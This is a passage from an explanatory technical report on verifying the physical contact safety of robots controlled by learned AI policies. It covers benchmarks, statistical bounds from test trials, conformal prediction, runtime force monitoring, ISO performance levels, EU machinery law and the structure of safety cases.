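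The robot receives camera images, information that vision software extracts from them, and its own position. The simulator uses the contact forces and the person's joint angles only for scoring, so a policy cannot use information that a real robot would lack. A run counts as safe only if the robot touches the correct body part and keeps the peak force within 35 N on the arm or 21 N on the abdomen. These limits are 35% of the clamping pain thresholds that Behrens and colleagues measured on healthy adults.

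He et al. tested three methods. The first was a conventional program in which a language model chooses among scripted movements. The second was VoxPoser, which uses AI models to map where the robot's hand should go. The third was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, with no extra training for this task.

| Method | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Median peak force (N) |
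|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted movements | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 |
| VoxPoser | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 |
| π0.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 15.4, all on the wrong body part |

Of the 102 runs that the scripted program completed, 23 exceeded the force limit, which a success rate alone would not show. VoxPoser touched people lightly, but often moved too weakly to push or scrub. A benchmark that scored only force would rank it first, although it left most of the work undone. The π0.5 result is weak evidence of how a model trained for bathing would perform, because in 106 of its 140 runs it never touched any part of the body.

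The size of the safety gap depends heavily on the 35% factor. If the limits were the full adult pain thresholds, the scripted program's safe success rate would be 72.1%, and only one completed run would exceed a limit. He and colleagues describe the factor as a conservative choice rather than a calibrated value. The score also has no pressure limit, so a hard edge passes at the same force as a soft sponge.

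The simulated contact forces have some basis in physical tests. He and colleagues used a Franka arm to push the forearm and abdomen of a medical training manikin, recorded how force rose with indentation, and adjusted the simulated tissue to match. They reused the forearm's settings for the upper arm and did not measure how the manikin's surface recovered after a push.

The manikin is not human tissue, and nobody has checked the simulated forces against a person. The calibration used controlled pushes, so it provides little evidence that the simulation is accurate for the forces in a fast collision or the friction in scrubbing. The benchmark can help a developer reject a rough policy early and choose which contacts to test with a PFMD. However, a simulated reading of 30 N on the upper arm does not show that the real force would stay below 35 N.

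## Verifying a policy that nobody wrote by hand

An engineer can measure only a few hundred contacts on a finished robot, but a learned policy may later make thousands more, with people and objects that nobody tested. Verification has to support a claim about those untested contacts. In conventional software, engineers can trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They can't do this for a policy with billions of learned parameters, so the evidence has to come from the policy's behaviour or from the program that limits it.

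### What clean trials prove

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability $p$ of exceeding a contact limit each time it touches someone. The chance of $n$ independent contacts without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. At the 95% confidence level, the highest $p$ still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

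After 300 contacts without a violation, the developer can claim only that the violation rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a robot that touches people 50 times a day would exceed its limit every other day on average.

A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer repeated the test until the robot passed. Suppose passing requires 300 contacts without a violation. A robot with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer makes ten small updates and repeats the test after each, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%, even if the updates leave the violation rate unchanged.

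The same arithmetic applies to operating time. With no dangerous failure in $T$ hours, the upper bound on the rate is $3/T$ failures per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need 18 months.

The contacts also have to be independent, which they rarely are. In the palm experiment by Mulkana and colleagues, none of 360 pick-ups exceeded 50 N. If the pick-ups were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.8%. But only 12 people took part. If the risk depends mainly on the person, for example on how steadily they hold their hand, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 360, and the bound rises to 22%.

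Test results from one setting may not hold in another. Suppose a developer tests a robot 300 times with adults and sees no failures, then sells it to families in which children account for 5% of contacts. The tests put the failure rate for adults below 1% but provide no bound for children, so the overall rate could be as high as about 6%, with most of the risk falling on children.

Retraining can change how the policy responds to any input, so the count for each new version starts at zero. If the developer of the 500-robot fleet updates the policy every month, each version collects about 167,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures in those hours, the developer could not claim a rate lower than 18 dangerous failures per million hours.

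### Calibrated force predictions

Four other approaches can support stronger or more specific claims, but each depends on further assumptions.

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumption | Effect of poor touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Force stays below a predicted bound in a chosen share of contacts | New contacts resemble the calibration contacts | The bound becomes too high to be useful |
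| Reachability analysis | No possible motion breaks the limit | Known bounds on the person's motion, the robot's motion and delays | The robot may already be pressing on someone at the start |
| Runtime monitoring | The robot detects a broken rule and starts a fallback | The force signal is accurate enough | Some contacts never trigger the monitor |
| Verified safety layer | Speed, torque or energy stays within a cap | The layer works, and the cap suits the contact | The cap has to suit the most dangerous contact within reach |

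Conformal prediction adds a margin with a known error rate to any force prediction, however crude. The engineer runs the robot into an instrument $n$ times and records how far each measured force $F_i$ exceeds the predicted force $\hat F_i$. The margin $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P\left(F_{\text{new}} \le \hat F_{\text{new}} + q\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

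and $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the engineer accepts. With 99 calibration contacts and an $\alpha$ of 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 22 N and the software predicts 60 N for the next contact, the force will stay within 82 N with a probability of at least 95%.

This guarantee holds if the new contact is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could have appeared anywhere among them without changing the statistics. The guarantee is also an average over all contacts, so if 5% of them involve the face, the bound could be wrong for every one of those and still meet the 95% target. The engineer can calibrate each body part separately, but that multiplies the number of tests. Covering very rare failures is also impractical, since an error rate of one in a million takes almost a million calibration contacts.

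Without touch sensing, the software may predict the same force for a light contact and a hard one, so the margin has to cover most of the difference. The guarantee would still be valid, but enforcing it would prevent the robot from doing most contact tasks.

### Calculating every possible motion

Reachability analysis replaces probabilities with worst cases. It calculates the set of all states that the robot and the person could reach:

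$$R(t) = \{\,x(t) : x(0) \in X_0,\ u \in U,\ w \in W\,\}$$

Here $X_0$ contains the possible starting states, $U$ the possible commands and $W$ the possible disturbances, including the person's movements. If $R(t)$ contains no unsafe state at any time up to a chosen horizon, the robot is safe for that period. The path-following shields by Römer, Thumm and their colleagues repeat a calculation like this at every control step.

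Parma and colleagues tested a conventional distance monitor with conservative worst-case assumptions. It assumes that the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 12.5 cm before it stops, and the person covers 56 cm in that time. With the monitor's 25 cm margin added, the arm has to start braking when the person is 94 cm away. Even an arm that has almost stopped needs 49 cm. A robot cannot keep that distance while handing someone a cup, so for such tasks the unsafe states have to be defined by force or energy.

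The 25 cm margin also has to cover errors in tracking. The camera software that Parma and colleagues used follows 18 points on the body, and the standard 18-point skeleton ends at the wrist. The margin must therefore cover the person's hand as well as any change in their acceleration while the robot brakes.

Some tools apply the same idea to a neural network and calculate all the outputs it could produce for a given set of inputs. This works when engineers can describe the set, as they can with a range of joint angles. But no formula describes all images in which a child's hand is near the gripper, and a proof about small changes to one photograph doesn't cover a different one. Shields avoid this problem by assuming that the policy could issue any command.

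Poor touch sensing enlarges the set of starting states. If the robot cannot tell whether it is already pressing on someone, the calculation has to start from the largest force the robot could miss. On the lightweight arm described earlier, that is 90 N for a contact 10 cm from the axis of a joint near the base. More force then builds up while the arm stops.

### Checking a force rule during operation

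A developer can also write the contact limit as a formal rule and have the robot check it continuously. In signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time, the ISO force limits for a hand could become

$$\square\,(F \le 280) \;\wedge\; \square\left(F > 140 \Rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\square_{[0,\,1]}\,(F \le 140)\right)$$

where $\square$ means "always" and $\lozenge$ means "at some point". The force may never exceed 280 N. If it exceeds 140 N, it must fall to that level within half a second and stay there for at least one second. Without the last condition, a momentary dip like the one in the *SafePR* clamping test would count as a release.

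Pagliarani and colleagues apply this kind of rule to predictions, using their force margin, which is positive as long as the force is within its limit. For each action $a$ the robot considers, software predicts a lower bound $L_\alpha(a)$ on the smallest margin that will occur. In validation trials, the actual smallest margin may fall below this bound in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The robot should take the action only if the bound is positive, and otherwise carry out a fallback the developer has defined. Conformal prediction is one way to calibrate such a bound.

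They also ask developers to report the typical gap between the bound and the actual margin, how often the robot used its fallback, and how long it took to return to a safe state. The gap matters because an extremely pessimistic bound would meet the target by preventing the robot from doing anything.

The tolerance $\alpha$ must be defined over a time period. Pagliarani and colleagues set it over a stated horizon in their example of a humanoid handing water to a hospital patient. At 50 handovers a day, a tolerance of 0.1% per handover allows one violation every 20 days on average. Keeping the risk of a violation below 1% over a year would require a tolerance of about one violation in 1.8 million handovers.

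Choosing between actions can also undermine the calibration. Suppose a robot considers 20 unsafe actions, and the bound for each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly positive. There is then a 64% chance that at least one passes the check. Developers should therefore validate the bound on the actions the robot selects, rather than on a random sample of possible actions.

The force margin can also fail to detect pinching. The formula adds up the pressure over the contact surface as a vector, so if that surface includes both jaws of a gripper, their opposing forces cancel and the margin stays close to its maximum while the gripper crushes a finger. Pagliarani and colleagues restrict their formula to blunt impact and sustained contact, and write that clamping, sharp objects and tools need additional criteria.

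A monitor also has to allow for errors in the force signal. On the UR10e arm described earlier, the allowance is about 42 N for a contact 30 cm from the second joint's axis, so to enforce a 140 N limit the monitor has to react at an estimated 98 N. For a finger caught 3 cm from the axis, the same torque error amounts to 416 N, which exceeds the limit, so no threshold would work.

### Performance levels

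The fourth approach is to verify a small, conventional program, such as one with a barrier filter, instead of the policy. The developer shows that this program keeps the robot within its caps for every possible command. Engineers can review and test it thoroughly, and retraining the policy doesn't affect the result. But a correct program gives no protection if an encoder or a brake fails, so the hardware needs a rating too.

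ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from a to e, and each grade covers a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. The last column shows how many hours without a dangerous failure it would take to demonstrate the upper end of each range by testing alone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
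| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |

Engineers calculate the level from the parts. A single chain of sensor, processor and brake that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average has 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level b. With a second chain that can stop the robot on its own, and automatic tests that detect 90% of dangerous faults, the function can reach level d. The standard also requires measures against faults that disable both chains at once, and a controlled process for writing and testing the software.

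This method works poorly for a neural network. A relay wears out at a rate that its manufacturer can measure, but a network fails when it receives an input that it handles badly. How often that happens depends on the surroundings, so the same network could be reliable in a warehouse and dangerous in a nursery. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake on the same image. Two different networks are better, but training on similar data can lead them to make similar mistakes. Automatic tests can detect a broken camera cable, but they can't detect that the network has overlooked a hand, because there is no correct answer to compare its output with.

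The required accuracy is also very high. Suppose people's hands enter the arm's path ten times an hour and every hand that a camera network misses causes a dangerous contact. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, the network may miss at most one hand in ten million. Demonstrating that miss rate by counting would take 30 million detections in a row without a miss.

### Does the policy need a certificate?

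If a rated layer keeps every contact within its limits, the policy arguably needs no certificate of its own. Even if the policy is wrong, badly trained or adversarial, the layer will still hold the robot to the same speed and force limits. Engineers already treat conventional motion programs this way, rating the emergency stop and speed monitoring rather than the program that welds a car door. Developers can also update the policy as often as they like.

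The argument is sound for the quantities that the layer limits, but those quantities don't cover every way a robot can hurt someone. A layer that caps steady force at 20 N makes a padded gripper harmless to most adults. If the robot is holding a knife whose point touches 1 mm² of skin, the same 20 N produces a pressure of 2,000 N/cm², almost seven times the highest clamping limit for a hand. The joint sensors can't detect whether the object is a knife or a spoon.

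Similarly, a cap that suits most healthy adults may be too high for frail people. The layer also does not limit the energy of a falling robot or a dropped load.

A developer can deal with some of these hazards without certifying the policy. They can choose a gripper whose shape cannot hold a blade, set the caps for the frailest person expected in the building, and have a conventional controller handle balance and bring the robot down safely after a fault. These restrictions limit what the robot can do, so there will be pressure to let a neural network relax them, for example by allowing a higher speed when it detects no children.

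That network would perform a safety function, because a mistake would raise the permitted speed or force. It would be safer to let the network tighten the caps but never relax them beyond a level that is acceptable without it. A mistake would then remove an extra precaution but leave the basic protection in place. This still requires a fixed cap strict enough for everyone within reach, including children.

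### What EU law will require

The EU Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. An amendment in July 2026 changed some of its rules on AI, but Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the regulation still applies from that date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the categories that need third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* adds that the rule covers systems built into a machine.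 The manufacturer of such a product cannot simply declare that it complies.

Annex III of the regulation adds requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Safety software must record data about its decisions and keep the data for a year, and a log must show which versions of the software were installed over five years. The requirement to stay within the task and movement space is not limited to safety functions, so it could apply to a learned policy even if a conventional layer provides all the protection. A workspace limit in that layer would help to meet it.

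The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before sale counts. Pierrick Balaire, writing for Cristal Standards (2025), argues that it does, because its behaviour still comes from training and can be hard to predict. The page also advertises AI assurance services, so its publisher has a commercial interest in a broad reading. The IoT M2M Council's example is an algorithm that updates continuously, which better fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving". Until the EU clarifies the term, a manufacturer that uses a frozen policy for a safety function should plan for an outside assessment.

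Under the July 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

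People disagree about what this means for safety. The website article *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a two-year limbo and argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record the driver could use to find out why. Their concern about the transition is reasonable, because outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions starts in January 2027, while the detailed AI requirements may follow 18 months later. The data records in Annex III should make missing evidence less of a problem, although they are meant for the authorities, not drivers.

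The regulation also affects software updates. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a risk, requiring new protective measures. A model update planned by the manufacturer therefore does not count, even if the robot behaves very differently afterwards. An owner's installation of another company's policy could count if the new risk calls for protective devices that require changes to the safety control system.

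The regulation excludes household appliances that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. This exclusion may cover some home robots, so their makers first have to establish which law applies.

### What has been certified

On 15 September 2026 the US company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without a barrier. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) calls it "built for" such work. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls it "designed to" do so, but names no certificate, contact limit or measured force. The robot is not yet in use. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, gives 2027 as the shipping date, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots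 expand* (2026) still described it as under development on 11 November.

Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. According to Claims Journal, a software-based safety control manages the response in real time. Koetsier reports that Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics, whose equipment includes a handheld stop button and systems that extend the robot's perception beyond its own sensors. A person holding the button cannot react in time to soften an impact, but can prevent the robot from continuing.

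These measures aim mainly to prevent contact. If the AI that detects people counts as a safety function with self-evolving behaviour, it will need a third-party assessment in the EU. The regulation requiring this takes effect in early 2027, when Agility plans to start expanding in Europe.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists some conventional safety functions on the earlier Digit: an emergency stop, a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d, and a stop that keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. The rating covers the controller's functions, not the policy. Agility still required these robots to work behind physical barriers.

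Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if none of them had a dangerous failure in that time, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be 46 per million hours, which is 46 times the limit for level d. The reports don't include the number of dangerous failures. The robots worked behind barriers, so the hours also provide almost no evidence about contact with people. Digit 5 is also a different machine from the robots that logged those hours.

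Certification is more advanced for sensors than for learned policies. Parma and colleagues write that manufacturers have begun to offer systems with certified real-time tracking of people, following a technical specification from 2022. These systems can send a person's position to a distance monitor, but they don't measure force. There appears to be no published certificate for the contact behaviour of a learned policy.

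### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It should start by stating that use. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend naming the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact, and any training or protective equipment assumed. The statement should be specific enough to test, such as "hands sealed cups to seated adults, with a padded gripper and no other objects within reach", because a claim like "safe around people" is too vague.

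The table sets out the main claims for a robot with a learned policy above a conventional safety layer.

| Claim | Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards covers the stated use | Risk assessment, simulated searches, logs of near misses | Check for new places, postures and tools |
| Each contact has a justified limit | ISO values or volunteer studies, with judgements marked as such | Review if the robot can touch new people or hold new objects |
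| The layer enforces its caps for any command | Proof, code review, performance level, tests with injected faults | Confirm that the software and settings are identical |
| The caps keep contact within the limits | Instrument tests at the caps | Repeat if the tool, load, padding or range of postures has changed |
| The robot can release a trapped person and reach a stable posture | Clamping tests, and fall tests for a legged robot | Repeat, including the moment when the policy resumes control |
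| The policy seldom needs correction | Logs of filter interventions, count of clean contacts | Start the count again |

The safety argument should still hold if the last claim turns out to be false. If the argument fails without that claim, the developer is relying on the policy for safety and needs the much stronger evidence that a safety function requires. For every other claim, the safety case should list the assumptions and explain how the robot or its owner would notice if one stopped being true. For instance, if the case assumes that nobody holds a knife near the robot, the knives need to be kept in a locked drawer or someone needs to supervise.

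A model update can also change the interface between the policy and the controller. Pei suggests recording the units and reference frame of the policy's targets, the length of each action chunk, the update rate and the delay. If a new model outputs millimetres where the controller expects metres, the targets will be a thousand times too far away. The safety layer should limit the resulting motion, and the developer can test this by deliberately sending it such commands.

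Calibrated predictions also need new calibration data after retraining, because the new policy may produce contacts unlike those in the old set. The developer can first run the new model on recorded images and compare its commands with those of the old one. This reveals large changes with little effort, but the recordings don't show what would happen after the new commands, so the developer must then test the policy on the real robot.

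People's behaviour can change even when the policy stays the same. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important example is someone who has come to trust the robot too much after many routine handovers, which single-session studies miss. They may reach into the gripper earlier than anyone did in the tests. The safety case should therefore include observations from months of use, and an update that makes the robot move sooner or faster is a reason to repeat the user trials.

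Finally, the safety case should specify how an update reaches the robots and who can withdraw it. A developer could release it to a few robots first, with the old version ready to restore. Before the release, the developer should set conditions for withdrawal, such as a single force above a contact limit or twice the usual number of filter interventions in a week.
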